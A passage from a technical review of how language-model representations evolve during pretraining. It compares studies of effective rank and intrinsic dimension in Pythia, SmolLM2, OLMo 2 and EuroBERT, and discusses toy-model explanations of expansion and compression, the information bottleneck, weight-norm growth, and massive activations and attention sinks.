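Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. Their first Pythia checkpoint is at step 10,000, after 21 billion tokens, so the collapse and at least the start of the expansion are missing from their data. The decline in all three Pythia layers would fit Li and colleagues' compression phase if the peak came before about step 20,000. The same explanation works for most of the SmolLM2 figures, which start much later.

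The last layer's effective rank must be so low because of the vectors themselves, since neither timing nor the choice of formula can explain it. Bernas and colleagues cite the original definition, which uses singular values and never gives a lower value than the eigenvalue version that Li and colleagues use.

#### MLP activations and averaged tokens

Li and colleagues measured the whole network's output at the last layer, while Bernas and colleagues measured only the MLP block's activations. Bernas and colleagues found that one principal component accounts for at least 70% of the variance in those activations at Pythia's last layer, at every stage they examined. The MLP block could vary mainly along one direction while the residual stream, which also carries the contributions of all the earlier blocks, varies along many.

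They also averaged the activations over each passage, whereas Li and colleagues used only the last token. Averaging reduces the variation between tokens in a passage and keeps what they share. Suppose token vectors have a variance of 1 in each of 101 directions. In 100 of these, the components vary independently from token to token. In the last, the component is constant within a passage, perhaps reflecting its topic. The effective rank for single tokens is 101. Averaging 100 tokens cuts the variance in each of the first 100 directions to 0.01, and the effective rank drops to 20.

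Gahtan and colleagues also average over tokens in their standard measurement, and they show that this choice has large effects in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector grows to as much as 310 times the typical length. When they used only the second token's vector, the gap between effective depth and its reference value grew from 24% to 41%. In Gemma 3 12B, the same change moved effective depth from above the reference to well below it. Including an extreme first token in the average could likewise lower the effective rank of Bernas and colleagues' vectors, although they didn't test this.

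#### The concept decomposition

Bernas and colleagues added another step before measuring anything. They approximated the matrix of activations, X, as a product of two smaller matrices:

X ≈ ZH, with every entry of Z at least 0

The rows of H are 600 learned directions, which they call concepts, and Z contains the amount of each concept in each activation vector. The method fits the data by reducing squared error, so it tends to represent high-variance directions well and may lose some of the weakest ones. Many weak directions together can add a lot to effective rank.

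The sample size makes the absolute values harder to interpret. The paper describes 100 text samples per checkpoint, averaged over their tokens. One hundred vectors can't have an effective rank above 100, but the paper reports 261 for the middle layer of Pythia. Bernas and colleagues must therefore have pooled several checkpoints, kept more than one vector per text or measured the concepts themselves. If they pooled checkpoints, some of the variance would come from changes in the model between checkpoints, and a falling effective rank could partly mean that the model was changing more slowly.

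The table also conflicts with their summary, which describes effective rank as well above both of their estimates of intrinsic dimension. They interpret this as a low-dimensional surface that spreads over many linear directions. But in Pythia's last layer, effective rank is below both estimates throughout training. It is about 2 for most of the run, while TwoNN gives 11 to 16 and the graph-based estimate is 4 to 6. Effective rank is also below both estimates in the last layer of SmolLM2 after the first stretch of training, and in the middle layer of EuroBERT from step 130,000 onwards.

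EuroBERT's layers don't change together, which is a different problem for a universal sequence. The effective rank of its first layer rises while that of its middle layer falls from 164 to 3. Li and colleagues found that layers do change together, but they studied only left-to-right decoders, and EuroBERT is an encoder. Applying their method to EuroBERT's checkpoints would show whether the difference comes from the architecture or from the use of MLP activations.

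### How anisotropy and effective rank can both rise

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue's share of the variance grows during pretraining. Effective rank can still expand as this happens, because it also depends on how the remaining variance is divided.

Suppose the leading direction accounts for 50% of the variance at one checkpoint, and five others account for 10% each. At a later checkpoint, the leading direction accounts for 60%, and forty others account for 1% each.

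| Measure | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Top-eigenvalue share | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 5 | 31 |
| Effective rank | 4.5 | 8.6 |

The top share rises and the participation ratio falls, taking IsoScore down with it, so all three indicate greater anisotropy. Yet effective rank nearly doubles. A formula that separates the leading direction from the rest shows why. If the top share is s and the remaining directions have an effective rank of r among themselves, then

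effective rank = C × r^(1 − s)

where C depends only on s and lies between 1 and 2. In the example, C hardly changes, from 2.00 to 1.96. The increase in r from 5 to 40 outweighs the smaller exponent, and r^(1 − s) rises from 2.2 to 4.4.

This compensation has a limit. At a top share of 0.9, the exponent is only 0.1, and the effective rank of a model with 1,024 dimensions can't exceed about 2.8 even if the remaining variance is spread evenly. Effective rank can therefore expand greatly while the top share rises moderately, but not when one direction holds nearly all the variance.

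The example can explain how Pythia's top share grows during the expansion phase, but only if the largest eigenvalue stands apart from the rest of the spectrum. Li and colleagues found that the decay exponent falls as effective rank rises. If the eigenvalues followed an exact power law, a lower exponent would also mean a smaller top share. Neither team reports both measures for the same vectors, so the top share may have grown only in Razzhigaev and colleagues' vectors, which cover all tokens. Computing both measures from the same eigenvalues would resolve this question.

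Bernas and colleagues' figures show a real case where two spectral measures disagree, in the opposite direction to the example. In Pythia's first layer, effective rank falls from 142 to 128 over the run, while the number of components needed for 70% of the variance rises from 88 to 96. This is probably because the leading part of the spectrum became more even while the tail of weak directions shrank.

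After the peak, effective rank falls while the top share levels off. These results are compatible. If the top share stays at 0.5, halving the effective rank requires r to fall to a quarter of its previous value. Average cosine can also grow during expansion, because centring removes the cloud's offset from the origin before effective rank is computed.

The example doesn't explain why Li and colleagues' results differ from Bernas and colleagues', because both groups used entropy-based effective rank and differed mainly in which vectors they measured. It also doesn't explain the extra turns in OLMo 2 7B's curve, which uses the same measure and method as the three-phase curves in Pythia.

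Pythia-6.9B's effective rank falls during the compression phase, but Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that its intrinsic dimension was still rising in every layer between steps 64,000 and 143,000. Both could be true if a few directions gain a larger share of the variance while neighbouring points come to differ in more ways. But the studies used different texts, so both quantities need to be measured on the same vectors to tell whether they really diverge.

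## Why would training spread representations out and then concentrate them?

In Pythia and OLMo 2, effective rank rises over a long stretch of pretraining and then falls, even though the loss declines throughout. Li and colleagues reproduced this expansion and compression in a model with only two matrices, which is simple enough to analyse by hand. Their explanation doesn't depend on attention or on any property of language.

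### A model with two matrices

Each training example in this toy model is an input vector that stands for a piece of text. The first matrix maps this input to a feature vector f with d coordinates, which corresponds to a language model's last-layer representation. The second matrix contains a vector wᵢ for each class i, where each class stands for a token in the vocabulary. The score for class i is the dot product of f and wᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ.

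Li and colleagues train the model by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. If η is the learning rate and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the vectors change at these rates:

change in f = η Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) wᵢ, summed over classes

change in wᵢ = η Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) f, summed over examples

A feature vector therefore moves towards the vector of its correct class and away from the vectors of the other classes. The first rule assumes that the inputs are orthonormal, meaning they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, adjusting the first matrix for one example would also shift the features of the others.

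Let F be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, W the matrix whose columns are the class vectors, and E the table of errors yᵢ − pᵢ, with one row per example. The two rules become

dF/dt = η E Wᵀ and dW/dt = η Fᵀ E

It follows that FᵀF and WWᵀ always change at the same rate. If they are equal at the start, as Li and colleagues assume, they stay equal, so F and W have the same singular values and share the same principal directions. Projecting the equations onto the k-th direction gives

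dσₖ/dt = η rₖ σₖ, with rₖ = uₖᵀ E vₖ

Here σₖ is the singular value, and uₖ and vₖ give the weight of each example and each class on the direction. The rate rₖ is large if growth along that direction would correct many of the remaining errors.

Each direction thus grows in proportion to its present size, like money earning compound interest. Li and colleagues call this a selection bias towards dominant directions. But proportional growth alone doesn't change the shape of the cloud. Suppose two directions have singular values of 2 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. If both double, the effective rank is still 1.65. It falls to 1.38 if the stronger one triples while the weaker one doubles, and rises to 1.92 if the weaker one triples while the stronger one doubles. The shape depends on the difference between the two rates:

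d ln(σ₁/σ₂)/dt = η (r₁ − r₂)

#### The rise and the fall

At the start, the model gives every class about the same probability, so with many classes each example has an error close to 1 at its correct class. A class with 100 examples therefore gets about 100 times as much total error signal as a class with one example, so frequent classes separate first. In the simulation, this happens in an opening stage, during which the principal directions of F and W also align.

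The model then becomes more confident about the frequent classes, its features spread out, and effective rank rises. Its errors on those classes become small, so rare classes account for a growing share of the remaining error. When the rare classes begin to form their own clusters, no unused dimensions are left, and the model has to reuse existing ones. After about 200 steps, the largest eigenvalue grows faster than the second largest, and effective rank falls.

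Li and colleagues estimate the growth rates only for the start of training, when the predicted probabilities are uniform, so the mathematics doesn't prove this last step. Their evidence that the remaining errors later favour the dominant direction comes from the simulation.

#### The controls

Li and colleagues repeated the simulation with one or more ingredients removed:

| Loss | Class frequencies | Feature dimensions | Effective rank after the opening stage |
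|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | skewed | too few for the classes | rises, then falls |
| Cross-entropy | equal | too few for the classes | keeps rising |
| Cross-entropy | skewed | 3 for 4 classes | keeps rising |
| Squared error | equal | not stated | rises and soon levels off |
| Squared error | skewed | not stated | rises and soon levels off |

They conclude that compression requires both skewed frequencies and a bottleneck, which they define as having fewer dimensions than classes. By that definition, the control with three dimensions for four classes still has a bottleneck. The control makes sense anyway, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and four class vectors can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, which needs only three dimensions. A bottleneck therefore really begins when there are two fewer dimensions than classes. Language models have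 many more tokens than dimensions, so they easily meet this stricter condition.

The squared-error runs are harder to interpret because, with skewed class frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent classes and never reached the stage at which rare classes would have to share directions. Squared error may prevent compression or just delay the learning that leads to it.

The opening stage appeared in every control, so skewed frequencies, a bottleneck and cross-entropy can't be the cause. The early collapse of effective rank in real models needs a separate explanation.

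### What the toy model leaves out

The assumption of a balanced start is probably harmless, because any initial difference between FᵀF and WWᵀ stays constant and becomes negligible as both matrices grow. The assumption of orthonormal inputs is more restrictive, and Li and colleagues call it unrealistic. When a transformer learns what follows one sentence, its predictions for similar sentences change too, but the toy model rules this out.

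Because the encoder is linear and has a single layer, the model can't explain why the phases also appear in a transformer's middle layers, which don't feed the softmax directly. The main simulation also appears to use only two feature dimensions, so its effective rank can't exceed 2. In real models, effective rank starts much higher and grows two- to threefold.

Under plain gradient descent, frequent classes are learned faster because their gradients add up. Language models are usually trained with Adam instead, which partly cancels this advantage by giving the vectors of rare tokens relatively large updates, so the order of learning may be less pronounced in a real model.

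Byte-level language models would be a good test of the toy model. They predict one of about 256 possible bytes, so a model with 1,024 dimensions has no bottleneck at its output. If the toy model is right, the effective rank of the byte-level model's representations should rise without later falling. If it does fall, compression doesn't require an output bottleneck.

### Condensation and rank collapse

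Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, suggest a possible cause of the early collapse, although they study the rank of weight matrices rather than representations. They analyse a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes. All its weights start near zero, at a scale ε much smaller than 1.

The attention scores are products of a query matrix and a key matrix, so they start at order ε², and the softmax gives every token almost the same weight. The output is then roughly the average token vector multiplied by the attention block's value matrix and the two MLP matrices, a product of order ε³. The query and key matrices add only a correction of order ε⁵, so the value and MLP matrices learn first.

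During this stage, the rows of the value matrix turn towards a shared direction, which Chen and Luo call condensation. The difference between the summed token vectors of the two classes determines this direction. The proof assumes that the weights already satisfy certain alignment conditions. In a one-layer transformer trained on synthetic data, nearly all the weights satisfied them within 200 steps.

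Once the three matrices have almost stopped changing, the query and key matrices start to grow according to

dQ/dt = M K and dK/dt = Mᵀ Q

where M is approximately constant. Each component grows exponentially at a rate set by one of M's singular values. If the two largest are 3 and 2, the leading component gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over the next one in five units of time. Relative to their total size, both matrices approach rank one. Chen and Luo saw the same order of events in a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, though they left out layer normalisation.

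Condensation could lower the effective rank of representations, because an attention block's output can't have a higher rank than its value matrix. If condensation causes the early collapse, smaller initial weights should deepen it. The later collapse of the query and key matrices restricts how tokens attend to one another, but it doesn't directly lower the representations' effective rank, because the value matrix can still pass on varied content.

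The theory covers only two classes and doesn't predict an expansion. Abbe and colleagues (2023), whom Lee and colleagues cite, found that transformer weights gain rank over training, which would fit the expansion better. The two results may describe different stages of training or different starting scales.

### Covering the inputs and predicting what comes next

The accounts so far start from gradients, but in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) start from what prediction requires. They trained a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads a sequence, to predict what a simulated agent would sense next while wandering around a square room. Five sensors registered the colour and distance of the walls, but the readings depended on only three hidden variables, the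 agent's two position coordinates and its heading.

As the network learned, the participation ratio of its internal states rose, while their intrinsic dimension, which the team measured with five estimators, stayed level or fell. The team attributes this to two opposed demands. The network has to keep many different observations apart, which spreads its states over many linear directions. It also has to represent how one observation leads to the next. Because that transition depends on only a few variables, representing it keeps neighbouring states close to a low-dimensional surface.

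A simpler task shows how the second demand works. The agent moves around a grid of 25 positions, each with its own random set of cards, and the network predicts the next set from the current cards and the chosen move. Stepping north onto a position leads to the same cards as already being there and staying put. The trained network gives these two situations the same internal vector. Apart from a final tanh function, that vector is the sum of one part for the position and one for the move:

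position below + step north = position above + stay put

The difference between the vectors for two vertically adjacent positions must therefore be the same everywhere. The same holds for the other moves, so the position vectors form a grid, even though the cards contain no information about the layout.

Recanatesi and colleagues compared 50 networks trained to predict the next observation in the room with 50 trained to reproduce the current one. Only the predictive networks recovered the hidden variables in a low-dimensional form. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) studies how this result depends on how far ahead a network predicts.

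The first demand also has some experimental support. When the team had a network predict arm movements, where the observations have few dimensions, the participation ratio rose less.

Lee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that the variety of the text pushes linear dimension up, while the need to find the factors behind it pushes intrinsic dimension down. This fits their finding that shuffling words moves the two measures in opposite directions in a trained model. It explains changes during training less well. In Pythia, both measures fall early and then rise for a time. Late in Pythia-6.9B's run, effective rank falls while intrinsic dimension rises, the opposite of the predicted pattern.

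The room has three hidden variables throughout, but a language model may keep discovering new predictive factors as it trains, which could raise intrinsic dimension. Allowing for new factors makes the account compatible with this rise, but doesn't explain why effective rank would start to fall. Lee and colleagues also note that work is still needed to separate the causal roles of the two kinds of dimension in prediction.

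### Discarding information about the input

An older theory does predict a late compression. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed that a network first fits its labels and then discards details of the input that the labels don't depend on. They measured this with mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For an input X, a label Y and a layer's output T, the ideal layer minimises

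I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much accuracy is worth relative to brevity. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck. It concerns the amount of information a layer keeps, whereas Li and colleagues' bottleneck is a shortage of dimensions.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with 12 binary inputs and up to seven hidden layers, and averaged the results over 50 random starts. The hidden layers quickly gained information about the label, then slowly lost information about the input for most of the run. They attributed the change to noise in the gradients. At first the gradients from different batches point in similar directions, and the weights move steadily towards a solution. Once the error is small, the noise dominates and the weights wander at random among settings that fit the data. They argue that this wandering erases irrelevant detail about the input.

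#### Objections to the theory

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), got the same compression when they computed each gradient from the whole dataset, which removes the batch noise. They also found that networks discard irrelevant information while fitting the labels, not in a separate later phase.

Another objection concerns the measurement. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh neurons, whose outputs level off near −1 and 1, and sorted each output into 30 equal bins between those limits. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.20 and 0.29, which fall in different bins. If the weights grow tenfold, the inputs become 2 and 3 and the outputs 0.96 and 0.995, which share the last bin. The estimated information falls, although the exact outputs still differ.

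Consistent with this, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a network of ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit, in which only the final sigmoid layer compressed. But saturation can't explain all compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a method that adjusts its bins to the outputs, and found compression in some ReLU networks but not others, and with several other activation functions that have no upper limit.

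According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), later work showed that a fall in mutual information is essentially geometric compression. If so, the theory restates the geometric finding, and its explanation depends on the disputed role of noise.

#### The theory applied to a language model

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on OLMo 2 7B. They scaled each hidden vector to length 1, compared it with a set of random directions, and estimated how much a token's identity reveals about which directions its vector lies near. Over pretraining, the representations first gained information about the tokens to be predicted and then slowly lost information about the input. The loss had nearly levelled off by the time the representations approached the theoretical limit.

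This resembles expansion followed by compression, but it may not be the same process. Conklin and colleagues report that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training, whereas Li and colleagues found a falling effective rank in Pythia models as small as 160 million parameters. The methods also differ in that Li and colleagues subtract the mean, which removes the cloud's offset from the origin, while Conklin and colleagues describe no such step. A growing offset could therefore make all the vectors point in similar directions and lower Conklin and colleagues' estimate, even if the differences between tokens remained.

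### Learning-rate decay, weight decay and the optimiser

The late fall in effective rank might be a side effect of the declining learning rate. A high learning rate keeps the weights jittering, which may add variance in many weak directions. As the rate falls, the jitter shrinks, and effective rank could fall with it. All the pretraining runs that Li and colleagues examined used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and a learning rate that declined after warm-up. The researchers didn't vary the optimizer or the schedule.

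Learning-rate decay is unlikely to have triggered compression in Pythia. Bernas and colleagues' measurements suggest that compression could have begun by about step 20,000, when Pythia's cosine schedule still kept the learning rate at about 96% of its peak. If compression began much later, decay would be a more likely trigger.

SmolLM2 allows a better test because its learning rate was constant for most of training. In Bernas and colleagues' data for the 360-million-parameter model, effective rank fell in the first and last layers while the learning rate was constant, so some compression can occur without a falling learning rate. In the middle layer, effective rank fell only later in the run, so the learning-rate schedule may contribute there.

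Weight decay has a subtler effect. In the toy model, adding decay of strength λ to both matrices changes the growth equation to

dσₖ/dt = η (rₖ − λ) σₖ

Weight decay applies the same λ to every direction, so λ cancels from the ratio of any two singular values and affects effective rank only indirectly. Without decay, the errors shrink towards zero, all the rates shrink with them, and the spectrum gradually stops changing. Decay keeps shrinking the weights, so some error always remains to be corrected. Directions whose rate stays below λ then shrink towards zero, while those that correct more error remain. Weight decay could therefore prolong compression, although the toy model compresses without it.

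#### Experiments that vary the recipe

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked rank in 4,084 small regression networks that differed in optimiser, depth, activation function and other settings. They mainly used stable rank, which is the total squared size of a layer's activations divided by the part of that total along the strongest direction. They counted a network as collapsed if the stable rank of its narrowest layer fell to 1.5 or below, meaning that one direction held at least two-thirds of the total.

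| Course of stable rank | Share of runs | Runs reaching a loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 43% | 35% |
| Collapsed and recovered | 5% | 83% |
| Low at the end | 26% | 41% |
| Stuck at nearly 1 | 27% | 1% |

The mix of these patterns varied considerably with the architecture, activation function and optimiser. Collapse followed by recovery was rare, which suggests that gradient training doesn't produce it automatically, and that the early stages seen in Pythia and OLMo 2 depend on something in their design or recipe. The runs that recovered had a high success rate, but this doesn't show that collapse helps, because learning well may itself cause the recovery. The networks learned from only 32 examples of random numbers, which contain no rare or common tokens, so these experiments can't test Li and colleagues' explanation of the late fall.

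Changing the data can also alter effective rank, as it did in the Qwen3-based model trained first on logical derivations. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained a finished Qwen3 model on numerical time series and computed the effective rank of all 28 layers at every saved checkpoint. They call the result selective compression. Because they started from a finished model, their experiment concerns adaptation to new data rather than the phases of pretraining.

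Branching a single pretraining run would separate these causes more cleanly. From a checkpoint near the peak of effective rank, one copy could continue with a constant learning rate, another with the normal decline and a third without weight decay, all on the same data. If effective rank fell equally in all three, neither the schedule nor weight decay could be causing the compression. A fourth copy, trained on text with the rarest tokens filtered out, would test whether rare tokens are responsible, as they are in the toy model.

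## Why do activation norms grow, and how do they distort the other measures?

In the toy model with two matrices, weight decay affects the shape of the cloud only indirectly, but it affects the length of the vectors more directly. The other measures all stay the same if every vector grows by the same factor. Most of them change dramatically if one coordinate, or the vector of one token in each text, grows far more than the rest, and both kinds of uneven growth happen in many language models.

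### Three kinds of growth

Within a single forward pass, the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer because every block adds to it. If the additions have equal lengths and unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so the stream's length grows as the square root of the number of additions. A 24-layer model makes 48 additions, so if the starting vector were as long as each addition, the stream would end up about seven times as long as it started.

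Residual stream vectors at a given layer may also be longer at later checkpoints than at earlier ones, and a norm curve over training shows this growth. The norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, can grow during training too. Larger weights don't always produce longer vectors, so the weight norm and the activation norm can move in different directions.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined the weights. In 104 checkpoints of T5-base, an encoder-decoder model with 220 million parameters, the norm grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of steps. Their explanation uses Pythagoras' theorem. If an update δ is at right angles to the current weights θ, then

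‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖δ‖²

If updates are perpendicular to the weights and equal in length, each adds the same amount to the squared norm of the weights, so 10,000 updates produce a norm 100 times the length of one update. The T5 data roughly fit these conditions. The cosine between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero, while the length of the updates increased only slightly.

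Weight decay sets a limit to this growth. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, it removes about 2ηλ‖θ‖² from the squared norm at each step. If an update has length cη, the gain and the loss balance when

‖θ‖² = c²η / 2λ

so the norm settles at a level proportional to √(η/λ). In short tests on small models, Merrill and colleagues found that strong decay prevented growth but that the norm usually still grew at 0.01, a common setting.

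Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, tested how much such a curve depends on learning. They ran the AdamW optimiser on random gradients, using the learning-rate schedule and weight decay of a real run. The norm of the simulated matrix closely followed that of the real model's output matrix, and with strong weight decay the two curves coincided. For this matrix, at least, the norm reflects the optimiser's settings and very little of what the model has learned.

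### Why the stream's length is nearly free

Many models normalise a block's input with RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by its root-mean-square coordinate, rms(x), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ:

y = γx / rms(x)

Doubling x leaves y unchanged. This also holds for Pythia's LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate as well. If the starting vectors and the outputs of all the blocks double, the model's predictions stay the same. The stream's length can therefore vary almost freely, but doubling the stream alone would halve the relative weight of later blocks' outputs. The argument doesn't apply directly to OLMo 2, which normalises its blocks' outputs rather than their inputs.

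Length has a much larger effect on the gradients. Suppose a small nudge to x changes y by a certain amount. If x were 100 times as long, the same nudge would turn it through an angle about 100 times smaller, and y would change by only about 1% as much. The gradient that passes back through the normalisation shrinks accordingly:

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ (largest gain) × ‖gradient at y‖ / rms(x)

This limit covers only the gradient that comes through the block. The gradient that flows straight back along the residual stream doesn't shrink.

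Activation norms can keep growing when the loss hardly constrains them. Velikanov and colleagues gave each weight matrix a learnable multiplier, so that its scale could be learned rather than held to √(η/λ). In models between 128 and 4,096 dimensions wide, the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks kept growing in the later stages of training, and the starting vectors grew to match. Wider models had longer outputs. The next-token scores, whose size does affect the loss, levelled off at about the same size at every width.

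They attribute the growth to drift along the direction that normalisation does not constrain. In another comparison, a weight decay of 0.002 on the multipliers suppressed it. Models without multipliers should drift less, because the balance between updates and weight decay fixes the size of their matrices. But the typical length of their vectors would depend partly on η and λ, and a late decline in length might reflect only the falling learning rate.

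### Massive activations and attention sinks

The growth described so far affects all tokens. A massive activation is a single coordinate so large that it makes one token's vector much longer than the others. Sun et al. (2024) call an activation massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations usually occur at the first token and have nearly the same value whatever the text.

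The same token is often an attention sink. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so when no earlier token is useful, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which every later token can attend to. The first token's value vector, the content that the head copies, tends to have a very small norm, so attending to it adds almost nothing.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tracked the first token through the layers of six models as they read maths problems. Its norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in the first six layers, and more heads began to attend to it (an attention sink) at the same depth. In the last layers, the norms of different tokens became similar again. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, but Queipo-de-Llano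 and colleagues found that they form in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B. During training, the first token's large norm and the attention sink both appeared at around step 1,000 in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B.

In a fully trained model, the attention sink can depend on the massive activation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the first token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens. The share of attention heads using that token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero.

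#### Gradient sinks

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that during training the influence runs the other way. If token t gives the sink a weight of aₜ, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for that token, then the gradient at the sink's value vector is

Σ aₜ gₜ, summed over the sink token and all later tokens

If 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token, and their gradients all point the same way, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of a single token. In real models, the gradients largely point in different directions, and Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average at the next 31 tokens. Since a long vector shrinks the gradient that passes back through the normalisation, a massive activation could protect the earlier layers from this large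 gradient.

They tested the idea by training models with a weaker gradient at the sink. They multiplied each value vector by r / (r + C), where r is the vector's squared length and C is a learned constant. This factor is small for sinks, which have short value vectors, and close to 1 for tokens with long value vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the excess gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. A control that changed only the gradients, and not the forward computation, had a similar effect.

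This is strong evidence that gradient pressure helps produce massive activations in Llama-like models, and it shows that a model can have sinks without them. The Llama 3 8B result is compatible with this, because heads that developed alongside a massive activation may come to depend on it, and deleting a block's output changes the token's direction as well as its length.

### Which coordinates become massive

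Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the largest coordinate in each layer, divided by the median, in nine Pythia models. By the end of training this ratio reached 83 in the 14-million-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter one, so small models have the same pattern without meeting Sun et al.'s threshold. Across 188 layers, a curve with five fitted parameters (A, κ, τ, t₀ and K) explained on average 98.4% of the variation over training:

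ratio at step t = A e^(−κx) ln x + K, where x = τt + t₀

The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then slowly, and the exponential eventually makes it fall back towards K. The curve peaks when κx ln x = 1. In the middle layers of the larger models, the peak would come after the end of training, so the ratio was still rising at step 143,000. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it generally peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined.

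The close fit shows that the growth is regular, but a formula with five parameters can fit many smooth curves, and this one doesn't explain why the ratio changes direction. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues took the early peaks as evidence of a poorly understood two-stage process in learning.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), three of the same researchers analysed Pythia checkpoints and trained their own models, mainly one with 51 million parameters, on about 2 billion tokens. They found that chance determines which coordinates become massive. In three runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, the three largest coordinates at the sink were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in the original run; 110, 345 and 27 in the next; and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. The position of the sink also varied between seeds.

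The top-ranked coordinates settle early in training and then stay the same. In the original Pythia-410M run, the three coordinates that ranked highest at the end had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, coordinate 221 ranked first, then 308, then 207, which stayed first from about step 5,000.

The gap between the top three coordinates and the rest took much longer to develop. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in Pythia-410M, the top three's share of the sink token's squared norm rose from 55% to 99%, mostly because they grew, but also because other large coordinates shrank on different schedules. The top three then declined slightly. McClendon and colleagues couldn't find what distinguishes the coordinates that stay large from those that shrink.

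The three survivors are also partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one lowered the average attention to the sink by 0.015 or less, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. A test in the 51-million-parameter model showed that the gradient at the sink depends on the norm of the token's whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate reduced the norm by only about 5%, and the product of gradient and norm stayed nearly constant whichever large coordinate the researchers removed.

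### Weight decay and the turning point

The need to shrink gradients could explain why a massive activation grows, but not why it stops growing, since a longer vector would shrink them even more. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay accounts for at least part of the change. They continued training the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak for 8,000 steps, with and without weight decay. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and kept the optimiser's accumulated averages.

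Without weight decay, the median absolute coordinate, a measure of typical activation size, kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual. Weight decay therefore causes the change from growth to shrinkage in this model, and the learning-rate schedule deepens the fall. The result is less clear for the largest coordinate, which was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling. The measurements also come from the sink token, so ordinary tokens may behave differently.

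In another experiment, the team varied the decay coefficient λ between 0.05 and 0.4 under the normal schedule. The massive activation peaked earlier with stronger decay, at a step that fell roughly in proportion to ln λ, and without decay it didn't peak during the run. The peak's height was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the decay about halved it.

#### The balance model

The team explains these results as a balance between growth and decay. Let w be the weights that write to the massive coordinate, and let g be the gradient for those weights after Adam has rescaled it. The outward push, as a fraction of the weights' present size, is

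G = −(w · g) / ‖w‖²

The weights grow while G exceeds λ and stop when the two are equal. If the coordinate's size m is proportional to ‖w‖ and the total push G‖w‖ falls as 1/m, then G falls as 1/m². The peak size, where G = λ, is then proportional to λ^(−1/2), as observed.

Merrill and colleagues' updates at right angles to the weights, combined with weight decay, lead to the same exponent and square-root growth before the peak. These two patterns therefore can't show whether the loss is driving the coordinate upwards or random updates are accumulating. A measurement in Pythia-410M favours the loss as the cause. Adam's rescaled gradients pushed the weights of the large coordinates outwards hard enough to overcome weight decay, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates was close to zero. The raw gradients were about 100 times too weak to overcome weight decay, so the large coordinates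 depend on Adam's rescaling as well as on the loss.

The model doesn't explain the decline after the peak. At the team's standard setting of λ = 0.1, the norm of the writing weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the coordinate shrank by about 19%. Since the weights were still growing after the activation began to fall, the balance can explain the peak only approximately, too. McClendon and colleagues say they don't know why the activation per unit of weight fell.

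#### What a peak can mean

Changing the weight decay λ can move or remove a turning point in activation size, so a turning point need not mark a new ability. This weakens the case for treating the early peaks in Pythia as stages of learning. It doesn't rule that out, because the earlier study measured a ratio and the weight-decay experiments measured sizes, which can move in opposite directions. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the massive coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but its ratio to the median kept rising to about 400 because the median fell faster. Testing the models with different λ on a range of tasks would show whether any ability shifts along with the peak.

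### How outliers distort the measures

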